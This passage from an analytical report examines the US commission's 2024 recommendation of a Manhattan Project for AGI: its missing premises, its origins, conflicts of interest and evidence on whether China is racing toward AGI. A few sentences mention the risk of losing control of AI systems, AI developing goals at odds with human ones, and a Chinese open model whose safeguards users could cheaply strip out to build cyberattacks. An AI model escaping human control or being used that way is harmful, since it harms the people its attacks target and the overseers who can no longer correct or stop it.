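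The report also cited evidence of propaganda. Microsoft reported in April 2024 that a group linked to the Chinese Communist Party had used AI-generated material in campaigns across 175 websites and 58 languages, including an attempt to influence Taiwan's election. This is a good reason to worry about Chinese uses of AI, but it shows that a country can do harm with existing models, including ones that are not the world's best.

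A box in the chapter covers diplomacy on AI safety. China attended the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023 and agreed to a common approach to identifying risks. Later that month President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on the subject, and these took place in Geneva in May 2024. China also supported an American-led United Nations resolution on AI in March 2024.

The Commission called this engagement "surface-level" because China avoided firm commitments on military AI. China had not joined an American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI or publicly answered a call to promise that only humans would control nuclear weapons. But on 16 November 2024, three days before the report came out, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

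In this box the Commission treated safety as a test of China's good faith. It did not ask whether the makers of a more capable AI system might struggle to control it, or whether a race might leave them less time to find out. The Commission also did not connect the talks to its AGI recommendation, although a program to race China to AGI could affect China's willingness to continue them.

### From the findings to a race

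The chapter suggests an argument for the AGI recommendation, though the Commission did not set one out. Leadership in AI could change the balance of power. The United States leads, but China is investing heavily and could close the gap. On this argument, Congress should fund a program to reach AGI first.

Someone could accept both findings and still reject the program. They might prefer to protect the existing lead with better export controls, or to help American companies and agencies make more use of the AI they have. To get from the findings to a race for AGI, the Commission needed at least four more premises:

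- Enough money and computing power can produce AGI within a useful period.
- The country that gets there first gains a decisive advantage.
- Private companies will not get there soon enough without a government program.
- China is trying to build AGI or soon will be.

The chapter has no evidence on whether money can produce AGI. For quantum technology, the Commission gave expert estimates that sensors could be useful between 2024 and 2029 and that codebreaking computers were unlikely before 2030. For humanoid robots, it named technical obstacles such as short battery life. It gave no date, cost or list of obstacles for AGI. The Commission could have made a respectable case in 2024, because models had improved steadily as developers used more computing power, and the heads of several leading companies expected AGI within years. AI has advanced quickly since then, which makes it more plausible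 that money can produce AGI.

The chapter offers only a general assertion about technology to show that reaching AGI first would be decisive, and it includes some evidence to the contrary. If Chinese companies can rent American chips and build on American models, an American lead may not last long. Ding's finding suggests that countries also differ in how well they use a technology once it exists. The usual reply is that AGI is different, because it could do AI research itself and turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. That argument would have connected reaching AGI first to a decisive advantage, but the chapter does not make it.

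The evidence mostly counts against the premise that private companies are too slow. According to the Commission, three American companies were already building computing systems that Chinese rivals could not match. The Special Competitive Studies Project listed a strong private sector among the reasons for American leadership. The only hint of a bottleneck is a White House meeting in September 2024, where officials and companies discussed how to build data centers quickly and supply them with power. That might justify faster permits or new power lines. The Commission could have argued instead that the government needs its own AGI and should not depend on a private owner, but that argument is about control rather than speed, and the recommendation does not settle who would own the system.

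The Commission had plenty of evidence that China wanted to lead in AI. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in 2024 it announced an "AI+" initiative to bring digital technology into traditional industries. Neither is evidence of a program to build AGI, and AI+ is mainly about applying AI. After publication, the main factual dispute was whether China was racing to build AGI.

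This premise matters most to the recommendation's call for "racing". Without a rival, the United States might still want AGI if it were achievable and decisive, but it could move slowly and test each system thoroughly.

A defender of the Commission could argue that a government should not wait for proof. Even a modest chance that AGI would give one country a decisive advantage might justify funding a program as insurance, especially when the American lead in models is only a year or two. This argument is serious, but it depends on the size of that chance, the cost of the program and the risk that the program itself would cause harm, and the chapter has no estimate of any of them. The commissioners did receive classified briefings, so they may have had evidence that they could not publish.

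### The February hearing

The Commission based part of the chapter on its 1 February 2024 hearing on current and emerging technologies, which commissioners Michael Wessel and Jacob Helberg co-chaired. In the AI section, it drew on three of the witnesses.

Ngor Luong, a researcher at the Georgetown center (CSET), testified about Chinese investment and the institutions behind it. According to CSET's summary of the testimony, Luong recommended basing policy on accurate assessments of China's technological power, carefully defining new limits on American investment in Chinese AI, and working with allies to track such investment. Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security, supplied material on the Chinese military's plans for AI. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, of the RAND Corporation, explained how generative AI could make Chinese influence operations cheaper, more convincing and harder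 to detect.

None of the testimony the Commission used in the AI section concerns AGI. The testimony helps show that China was investing in AI and wanted it for military and political purposes, but it does not supply any of the four missing premises. If a witness raised AGI, the Commission left that testimony out of the chapter.

Other recommendations are easier to trace to the hearing. Edward Parker of RAND described the many different parts that quantum computers need, and the Commission proposed a plan for quantum supply chains. Michelle Rozo, vice chair of a national commission on biotechnology, testified that the Chinese government had made combining AI with biotechnology a higher priority than Washington had, and the Commission asked for large federal investments in biotechnology. The recommendation for a Manhattan Project for AGI has no similar connection to what the witnesses in the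 AI section said.

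## Where the proposal came from and how officials received it

Michael Kuiken, one of the Democratic appointees, brought the AGI proposal to the Commission. He told Axios this in February 2025, in a joint interview with Randall Schriver, then the vice chair. Kuiken described what he had said to the other commissioners "when I put this idea on the table", but did not say when that was or where he had found the idea. Several earlier documents resemble the recommendation, and one of them involved another commissioner, but none has a documented link to it.

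### A forecast and two draft orders

The best known is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected a few more leaps in AI to alarm Washington first, and perhaps a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons. He thought officials would start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project.

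Aschenbrenner wrote that his main claim was a forecast and not advice, but he also argued for the project. He thought private companies probably could not protect their models from Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies. He did not want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to have sole command of what he expected to be the world's most powerful weapon. He also feared competing companies would rush past safety problems, whereas a government project with a clear lead could give up some of that lead to solve them. He was confident that the alternatives to a government project were worse, though he was not confident that the government would be competent.

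Aschenbrenner compared the project to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He suggested that it could be a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and AI laboratories that had more or less voluntarily merged, rather than a state laboratory. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He wanted Congress to be informed, which it had not been during the wartime project, and proposed that the Senate confirm the new project's senior officials. Allied democracies would join, and other countries would share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

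Whether or not the commissioners borrowed from Aschenbrenner, their recommendation shares his wartime comparison, his goal and his reliance on private companies. But it leaves out allies, and it leaves out his main reasons for wanting the government involved at all, which were security, the chain of command and safety.

The commissioners could easily have come across the essay. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), summarized it for a general audience within weeks, and Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media that September. But Axios also described it as a synthesis of "high-level Silicon Valley conversations", so a commissioner with friends in the industry could have heard the same ideas without reading it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a paper on the security of a national effort to build superintelligence, cites the essay and the Commission's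 report together as examples of growing calls for government involvement. This is evidence of a trend, but it doesn't show that the essay influenced the report.

Donald Trump's allies were also using the Manhattan Project comparison. In July 2024, The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* described a draft executive order that would start a series of such projects to develop military technology. The draft also called for an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", and for industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and secure them against foreign adversaries. The Post did not report any mention of AGI, and several military projects are quite different from a single program to build a general system.

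An anonymous source told the Post that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank led by former Trump officials, had worked on the draft. The institute said the document did not represent its official position. The Trump campaign sent the newspaper an older statement saying that only Trump or authorized members of his campaign could announce policy.

In May 2024 a sitting commissioner, Jacob Helberg, and several associates were preparing another draft order, this one for a possible second Trump presidency, according to the Daily Herald's *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules*, which reprints a Washington Post story. The order would have dismantled the Biden administration's AI rules. The group also planned to push the government to put money into AI grants and contracts, which is close to the Commission's first bullet point. Helberg declined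 to comment on the order. Neither story establishes whether the May and July drafts were the same document.

Kuiken, the former aide to Schumer, said that he proposed the idea himself, and no published account contradicts him. This suggests that the recommendation did not start as a Trump-aligned plan that Helberg brought to the Commission.

### What the commissioners argued

The Commission's two leaders did not mention the AGI recommendation in their prepared remarks on the day the report came out. In *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, Cleveland (2024) named AI once, in a list with semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology, and said that progress in these areas would define economic opportunity and security power for any country. Cleveland then summarized the technology recommendations as export controls, limits on imported communications technology, reviews of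 American investment abroad and coordination with partners. The only proposal Cleveland called "strong" concerned unsafe packages from China.

*Opening Statement of Reva Price, Vice Chair* (Price, 2024) covers Iranian oil, Russia's war in Ukraine, pressure on Taiwan, censorship in Hong Kong and China's armed forces, but does not mention AI. Price and the chair had divided the report between economics and security, and a program to build AGI did not fit neatly into either half. Neither mentioned the proposal, which all twelve commissioners had agreed to put first, although their remarks did cover toys with toxic paint.

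Kuiken presented the case for the proposal at the event. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he called being the "first mover" on AGI critical and said the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China got there first. His argument added a premise missing from the chapter on AI, that the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage. But in the remarks the newspaper quoted, he did not explain why the disadvantage would be perpetual.

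He gave Axios a better argument, saying he had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. An official who accepts this does not need proof of a Chinese AGI program before acting. The argument looked stronger by the time of the interview because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had startled the American industry in January 2025 with a model close to the best American ones.

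But DeepSeek showed only that a Chinese company could catch up quickly with existing kinds of AI, which made a lasting first-mover advantage look less likely. Kuiken's reasoning could also justify a crash program in almost any technology. If officials should assume that China may be secretly ahead, a lack of evidence would never count against such a program.

Schriver drew a different lesson from DeepSeek, telling Axios that the timing was helpful because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. His argument supported another of the Commission's key recommendations and did not depend on AGI.

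Helberg told Reuters on the day of the release that countries "first to exploit" rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). His statement was about exploiting a technology, which is different from inventing it. He also said that China was "racing towards AGI", a much stronger claim about China than any in the Commission's chapter on AI.

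When asked, in effect, what a public-private partnership might do, Helberg suggested faster permits for data centers, because energy infrastructure was a bottleneck for training large models. This idea is sensible but much narrower than a Manhattan Project, since Congress could speed up permits without creating a program, choosing AGI as a goal or paying any AI company.

### Contracts or a state laboratory?

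Axios asked the two commissioners what the project would involve. Kuiken answered that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He said the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also been contracts with industry.

Kuiken's answer best fits the most modest reading of the recommendation, a purchasing program. He was not describing a laboratory staffed by civil servants or a government takeover of OpenAI and its competitors. His answer also confirms that the Commission deliberately left the design of the program, including the choice of agency, to somebody else.

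Kuiken's history is right but leaves out that the wartime government owned the main plants and the bomb. Later in the interview, he said he "would rather have the United States government with this capability" than China's. If he meant that the government should control the system, ordinary contracts for access would not be enough.

Schriver was also speaking for himself, more than two months after the report came out. The other commissioners had approved a text that permits several kinds of program. He did not describe the project in the published excerpt of the interview.

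Kuiken's remark about American control was a reply to a question about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. He said that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". This does not address the concern, because if the developers cannot control the system, neither government has the capability in any useful sense. Kuiken accepted that there were "definitely risks along the way" and said that people would have to confront them, but he proposed no safeguards in the published excerpt.

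Axios then asked whether a race to AGI called for stronger regulation. Schriver thought the Trump administration wanted to free companies to innovate but was not "completely allergic" to rules. He said the question did not worry him yet, and that he would be more concerned if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead.

### Helberg's other job

While serving on the Commission, Helberg was a senior adviser to Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. He had previously worked on policy at Google. His 2021 book, *The Wires of War*, called for close cooperation between Washington and Silicon Valley against China and other rivals. According to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile from a watchdog group, Kevin McCarthy admired the book and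 appointed him to the Commission while Speaker of the House.

Critics raised the conflict of interest well before the AGI recommendation. The Intercept's *Tech Official Pushing TikTok Ban Could Reap Windfall From U.S.–China Cold War* (2024) appeared in March, when Helberg was campaigning against TikTok. Experts told The Intercept they saw no legal conflict that would bar him from the Commission. But Bill Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, called it a "clear conflict-of-interest" for a Palantir adviser to make sensitive recommendations about China. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight wanted Helberg to clarify whether he was speaking as an adviser to Congress or to Karp. Helberg's official biography began with his Palantir job, but nobody mentioned it at the Commission's February 2024 hearing, which he co-chaired.

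In the May 2024 story about Helberg's circle, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the broader complaint that its members wanted the government to fund their products and otherwise leave them alone. Helberg called this kind of criticism "unhealthy". He said that companies had profited from making weapons in the Second World War and that the whole country had benefited even more. He was right that a policy can enrich its supporters and still be good for the country, but the comparison only works if the threat from China is as serious as he believed.

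The AGI program might have helped OpenAI more directly than Palantir, since the Commission wanted to fund "leading" AI companies. Helberg also had personal and financial ties to OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, officiated at Helberg's 2018 wedding to the investor Keith Rabois, who is now a managing director at Khosla Ventures, an OpenAI investor.

Details of these holdings became public after Trump chose Helberg for a senior economic post at the State Department. The Tech Transparency Project, another watchdog, noted in *Working the Refs* (February 2025) that Helberg had served on the panel behind the "Manhattan Project-like" proposal. His 2025 disclosure listed assets worth at least $112 million. These included between $100,001 and $250,000 of Palantir stock, which he promised to sell within 90 days of his confirmation. He planned to keep his stakes in OpenAI, SpaceX and the weapons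 maker Anduril, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Palantir Adviser to Keep SpaceX, OpenAI Stakes in Trump Role* (2025).

Shaw (2025), in *Tech Insider Helberg Poised to Shape U.S. Foreign Policy*, found no substantial discussion of Helberg's conflicts of interest at his confirmation hearing on 10 June 2025. Helberg took up the post and that December launched Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

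None of these critics produced evidence that Helberg wrote the AGI recommendation, or that Palantir or OpenAI was involved in it. He had one of the commission's twelve votes. His interests are a good reason to check his claim about China against independent evidence, but they do not make it false.

### Headlines and a quiet Washington

Some press coverage implied that the proposal came from Congress. The Decoder's headline, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, was wrong, although the article correctly described a commission's recommendation. Valverde (2024) made the same mistake in the first sentence of *US Congress Eyes Manhattan-Style Project to Lead AGI Development*, writing that Congress was already "considering" the program. Valverde also reported significant support from the technology industry and named Altman and Google's chief executive,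 Sundar Pichai, but quoted neither. The web address of the Washington Times story contains the words "lawmakers push", but the story quotes no members of Congress.

Reporters often call the Commission a congressional commission, so the confusion is understandable, but Congress only received the proposal. A Chinese official who read only the headlines might have thought the United States was much closer to starting an AGI program than it was.

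No named member of Congress is known to have commented publicly on the AGI recommendation, for or against, between November 2024 and mid-2025. No public comment is known from the outgoing Biden administration, the incoming Trump administration or serving defense officials either, even though the Commission wanted the secretary of defense to give the program its DX rating. Some of these people may have commented in private or in places that are hard to search.

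No senator or representative appears to have publicly offered to sponsor a bill in the first months after the report's release, though this did not necessarily mean they opposed the idea. Axios described a broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China, and the commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials in February 2025. Congress was then preoccupied with reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending changes with a simple majority.

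A week before the Commission reported, OpenAI published a blueprint for American AI strategy that also called for more government funding. OpenAI would have been an obvious candidate for the contracts Kuiken had in mind, so its support for public funding is weak evidence that the country needed the program.

Outside government, several people with defense experience shared the Commission's goal but rejected its model. In April 2025, Matt Chessen and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, argued in Lawfare that American leadership in AGI was vital but that a Manhattan Project was the wrong way to achieve it. They wrote that a secret, centralized program would concentrate power and increase public suspicion of AI, and they preferred the Apollo program as a model. In March 2025, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and two co-authors had also opposed a Manhattan Project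 for AGI, Fortune (2025) reported.

Part of this disagreement is about the name "Manhattan Project." Kuiken treated Apollo and the Manhattan Project as examples of government contracts with industry, while Chessen and Martell saw a choice between an open program and a secret one. The Commission had not asked for secrecy, so Chessen and Martell's objection applies more to the comparison than to the recommendation's two bullet points.

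Their other objection, to the substance of the proposal, was that the United States could lose if it turned AI development into a contest of state-backed construction. Progress in AI depended on enormous investments in chips, data centers and power, and China was very good at building infrastructure on that scale. Its plans included 150 new nuclear reactors.

*America's Superintelligence Project* notes that many parts for American data centers come from China, and that a project that used them could expose its most sensitive sites to spying or sabotage. Replacing those suppliers would take years, and a DX rating would not have made their parts safer.

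## Whether China was racing to build AGI

On the day of the release, Jacob Helberg said that China was "racing towards AGI". This is the most definite public claim about China's aims that any commissioner is known to have made. Tong's Reuters story included no evidence for it and quoted nobody who doubted it.

Helberg could have meant that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, that the Chinese government spends heavily on AI, or that the government is running a crash program to reach AGI before the United States does. Only a crash program would be a counterpart to what the Commission wanted Congress to fund. Companies can pursue AGI and the government can heavily subsidize AI without such a program, yet people on each side of the dispute have often treated evidence about companies or subsidies as if it settled the matter.

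### A critique on the same day

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who was writing a book about the pursuit of superintelligence, replied to Helberg within hours. He had searched the Commission's report for mentions of AGI and found them only where the commissioners urged the United States to build it. He asked why the Commission had left out its evidence that China was rushing to build AGI, if it had any, but he did not claim that China wasn't. He also asked Helberg for comment and had received no answer when he published.

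Lovely also cited the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which aims to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. It set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry, which Lovely put at about $190 billion in 2024 money. He also cited a forecast that the market would reach $155 billion in China and $224 billion in the United States by 2030. He concluded that the planners had ordinary industrial growth in mind, since some forecasters think AGI would make whole economies grow many times faster than they do now. He left out a second target of 10 trillion yuan for related industries, which appears in the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*. That target makes the plan more ambitious than he implied, but it is still a plan for industrial growth.

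He also listed technical errors. The commissioners misnamed ChatGPT and confused it with the models that run it. They called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model", and wrote that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text", which doesn't describe anything the technology does.

The episode reminded Lovely of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. John F. Kennedy used the warning in his presidential campaign. According to Lovely, later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four such missiles when the United States had dozens.

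The comparison to the missile gap is a fair warning that an unsupported claim can be used to justify a large military program. But the Soviet Union was building missiles, and the Americans were wrong about how many, so the comparison gives reason to doubt the size of a Chinese AGI effort but does not show that there was none. Satellites settled the question of Soviet missiles within a few years, whereas satellite photographs of a data center cannot show what its owner hopes to build in it.

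One reader objected that a public plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, because almost everyone changed their minds about AI in between. The reader also argued that someone can get technical details wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. Both points are sound. The errors are irrelevant to China's intentions, but they are a reason to want evidence before accepting a commissioner's claims about AI. The reader doubted that China was racing yet and worried that an American program might persuade it to start.

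Lovely answered that the Commission's failure to find evidence that China was racing to build AGI was itself fairly convincing evidence that it wasn't. The commissioners had staff who read Chinese and clearance to see classified information, so their failure would be convincing if they had looked. But nothing in their chapter on AI suggests that they investigated whether China wanted AGI.

### What Chinese companies want

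Executives at several leading Chinese AI companies have named AGI as a goal. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he hopes to create it, as the writer Johanna Costigan noted in *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum of specialists. In 2025 he acknowledged that DeepSeek was betting on three routes to AGI: mathematics and programming, ordinary language, and models that handle images and sound as well as text. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, according to *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025).

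These executives had commercial reasons to state such goals. Alibaba rents out the computing power needed to pursue them. The head of Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, described his company's path to AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public. But American executives have the same incentives, and few people conclude from this that OpenAI does not want AGI.

Others in the Chinese industry are less interested in AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, argues that China should use AI to solve practical problems of development and leave AGI to the Americans. Zilan Qian reported in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that many Chinese researchers on AI governance believe DeepSeek, and perhaps now Z.ai, are the only Chinese companies really pursuing it.

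Qian also observes that a company's statements are a poor guide to its work. American developers mostly expect to reach AGI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, announced in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days and learned from its own work. Neither organization described this as a step toward recursive self-improvement, so an analyst who only searched Chinese announcements for that phrase would miss both.

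By late 2026 some Chinese researchers were talking about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post by the blogger jacquesthibs. The blogger had the impression that Chinese companies now took AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

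If Helberg meant that some of China's best AI companies were trying to build AGI, he was right, and he could have quoted Liang in 2024 to support the claim. But Qian found that Chinese scientists often have a different kind of AGI in mind, because they think human-level intelligence requires a body. In their account, a model learns to predict how the physical world responds to a robot's actions, the robot acts, and the results train the model further. That loop is much slower than one in which software improves software. The approach also suits a country with plenty of factories and a shortage of advanced chips, and Qian suspects that the shortage helped make the theory attractive.

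### Where the state's money goes

The Chinese government spends heavily on AI, although nobody outside it seems to have a reliable total. Much of the money reaches companies indirectly. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 about a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) names AI for robots and other machines as one of the fund's main targets.

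Contributors to the DigiChina forum described other channels of support. Chinese banks had lent 3.63 trillion yuan, or about $500 billion, to small and medium-sized technology firms by the end of 2025, though most of those firms do not develop AI models. Subsidies had reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centers that use Chinese chips. The finance ministry had proposed treating domestic products as 20 percent cheaper when government buyers compare bids.

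The Republican chairmen of two US House committees took a similar view of state support. In a joint report released on 20 November 2026 under the headline *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they wrote that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power were keeping leading Chinese developers going despite heavy losses. They believed Beijing aimed to win market share and make foreign companies dependent on Chinese models.

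Despite this public support, Chinese laboratories have far fewer resources than their American rivals. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than four times Alibaba's planned annual spending, and four American companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Chan testified that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything depended on computing power and a race to AGI.

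He did tell the committee that China was pursuing a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own semiconductors. China set ambitious targets in 2014 and sped up the effort after the United States cut Huawei off from Taiwanese factories and later restricted sales of AI chips. Huawei now coordinates a network of chip factories and equipment makers. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine, which Western export rules keep out of China, though commercial use is probably years away.

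The Chinese government funds AI heavily, but it spreads the money across chips, robots, electricity, cheap open models and the use of AI in ordinary businesses. Some of this would help a Chinese lab build AGI, and better chips would help a lot. But a government that only wanted productive factories and independence from American suppliers would fund most of the same things.

### Is there a crash program?

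The chip effort gives a rough idea of how a Chinese crash program looks from outside. It has a stated goal, deadlines, a leading company and measures that officials call extraordinary. A program to reach AGI first would presumably also put scarce chips and top researchers under a single authority.

Chinese planners did mention something like AGI in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which was approved in March 2026 and sets national policy from 2026 to 2030. They encouraged several kinds of AI research and added a phrase about exploring paths toward *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The translation affects how alarming the phrase sounds. Costigan prefers the second, which implies a tool with many uses and doesn't compare it to the human mind. A commenter on the March 2026 online post *China declares AGI development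 to be a part of 5 year plan* pointed out that similar words had appeared in the 2017 plan.

Qian makes the better argument for the 2026 text, because the next sentence of the plan uses a separate term for general-purpose large models, so the planners seem to have had two different things in mind. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) also treats the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The planners probably meant AGI, or at least wanted researchers who pursue it to feel welcome.

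The planners proposed only modest steps toward AGI. They wanted researchers to "explore" paths to it, but called for extraordinary measures to achieve decisive breakthroughs in semiconductors, machine tools and a few other technologies. The phrase about AGI takes up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. The planners' goals for brain science also include a brain-inspired general intelligence system, but the rest concern matters such as treating brain disease. Neither passage has a budget or a date. The government's work report for 2026 does not mention AGI.

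The planners were far more definite about using AI. The AI+ initiative, which the State Council expanded in August 2025, aims to integrate AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030, according to VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026). The economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the new five-year plan, up from six in the previous one. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also concluded that Beijing was prioritizing wide use of AI over an exclusive focus on the most advanced systems.

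China's use of computing power is harder to reconcile with a secret AGI program. Chinese planners called for feasibility studies of very large AI computing clusters while American companies were already building data centers that draw a gigawatt of power. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at Trivium, found that the plan was mostly meant to make better use of the hardware China already had. Only about 28 percent of computing there runs in the cloud, compared with about 60 percent in the United States, so scarce chips are spread across many small data centers. A government in a hurry to build AGI would probably have started by moving those chips to its best laboratory.

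### The case that Beijing wants AGI

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank that follows Chinese policy, makes the strongest opposing argument. He says the Communist Party wants both to spread the use of AI and to pursue AGI. In his view, widespread use brings growth and political support, while frontier research could eventually give the state an AGI it controls.

His best evidence concerns local governments. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with the core mental abilities of a human being. Its director, Zhu Songchun, had returned from a career at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2023 the city published measures to explore "new paths toward AGI", with shared computing power, open training data and research on brain-inspired systems. In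 April 2025 Shanghai officials divided AGI into subfields, such as spatial and group intelligence, and set up a program of work on them.

Some of his other examples are weaker. Inner Mongolia held a "general artificial intelligence" competition that drew more than 120 companies, and Anhui province co-hosted another that drew over 300 teams and offered subsidies to winners who moved there. Both were contests in applying AI, and provincial officials had good reason to use a fashionable term for an ordinary effort to attract business.

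Johnson can only infer whether the national leadership supports AGI. At a Politburo study session in 2018, Xi Jinping called on scientists to venture into unexplored parts of AI. Xi did not mention AGI, but Johnson calls the speech a blueprint that "presupposed AGI ambitions". In April 2025, Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Johnson takes this as tacit support for AGI because DeepSeek had just shown that Chinese companies could get near the frontier. Xi clearly wants China to lead in AI, but by Johnson's method almost any ambitious speech about AI would count as a speech about AGI, so it is hard to see what evidence could prove him wrong.

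In 2025, William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of CSET, the Georgetown research center that the Commission relied on for several of its figures, made a related argument about Wuhan. Officials, research institutes and companies there were using AI in industry, commerce and the supervision of residents so that it could learn from the real world. The researchers saw this as a route to AGI that does not depend on ever larger language models, and they expected other cities to copy it. Their argument is a valuable correction to assessments that count only language models and Nvidia chips. A large Chinese effort of this kind might be easy to miss because it would look like a smart city project, but for the same reason, a smart city project is weak evidence of an effort to build AGI.

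Chinese scientists who want AGI have access to China's top political bodies. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as a machine that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, opened the April 2025 Politburo session with a briefing. Zhu joined China's highest political advisory body in 2023 and proposed there that China treat AI with the urgency of a nuclear weapons program. This was in effect the Commission's recommendation, made more than a year earlier to a body that, like the Commission, can only advise. No public evidence shows that China's leadership adopted it.

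In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan described it as the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The journal did not propose slowing down, and some readers took the piece as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, it shows that an official Party journal was discussing runaway AI, which the Commission's chapter had left out.

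Qian's description of Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" fits this record best. To be "AGI-pilled" is to believe that AGI is coming soon and will change everything. Chan used almost the same phrase on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), and testified flatly that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. His statement was probably too strong, given the five-year plan and the institutes in Beijing. But half a sentence about exploring AGI, several rival theories and a few city programs do not amount to a crash program.

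Helberg's claim was therefore unsupported if he meant the Chinese state. Two years later it is still unsupported, though closer to the truth than it was in 2024, because most of the national evidence in Johnson's and Qian's accounts dates from 2025 or later. A secret program remains possible, since Chinese leaders have more power to keep secrets than Roosevelt did. But an AGI program would need an enormous number of chips, and the companies that would be its natural contractors spent 2026 competing with one another, raising money on the stock market and looking for computing power abroad.

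### The gap at the end of 2026

The gap between Chinese and American models was by then much smaller than the one to two years that the Commission's sources suggest. VandeHei reported in September 2026 that most experts put it at about half a year, though nobody had a reliable way to measure it and every new model changed the estimate. David Edelman of MIT, who was on the Brookings podcast with Chan, gave a range of three to 18 months, depending on whom one asked. These estimates cover only models that people outside the companies can test, and American companies have held back some of their strongest systems.

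Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 surprised American observers in 2026. An essay in The Wire China, a business magazine, argued that the models should also shock anyone who took Beijing's interest in practical uses as proof that Chinese laboratories had no interest in the frontier. The models are good evidence of the laboratories' aims but much weaker evidence of the government's, because a government can want cheap and capable AI without wanting AGI.

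In computer security, a six-month lead may no longer offer much protection if the trailing country gives its models away. The foreword that the House Homeland Security Committee published in November describes an American developer's test of Zhipu's newest model. The model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its maker had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu had let anyone download its model, and a user could strip out the safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The chairmen concluded that the United States could not assume it was safely six months ahead, although their example is consistent with a gap of about that length.

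Observers disagree about how the Chinese companies got so close. The chairmen credited much of their progress to distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Federal investigators had found Chinese developers using fake accounts to collect such answers from American models in bulk. The Commission noted in its *China Bulletin* (2026) that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai all faced such accusations. Chan agreed that the practice was serious and the United States should stop it, but he argued that there was a limit to how much it could improve a model. American researchers recognize real inventions in the papers that Chinese companies publish, especially methods for getting more out of limited computing power.

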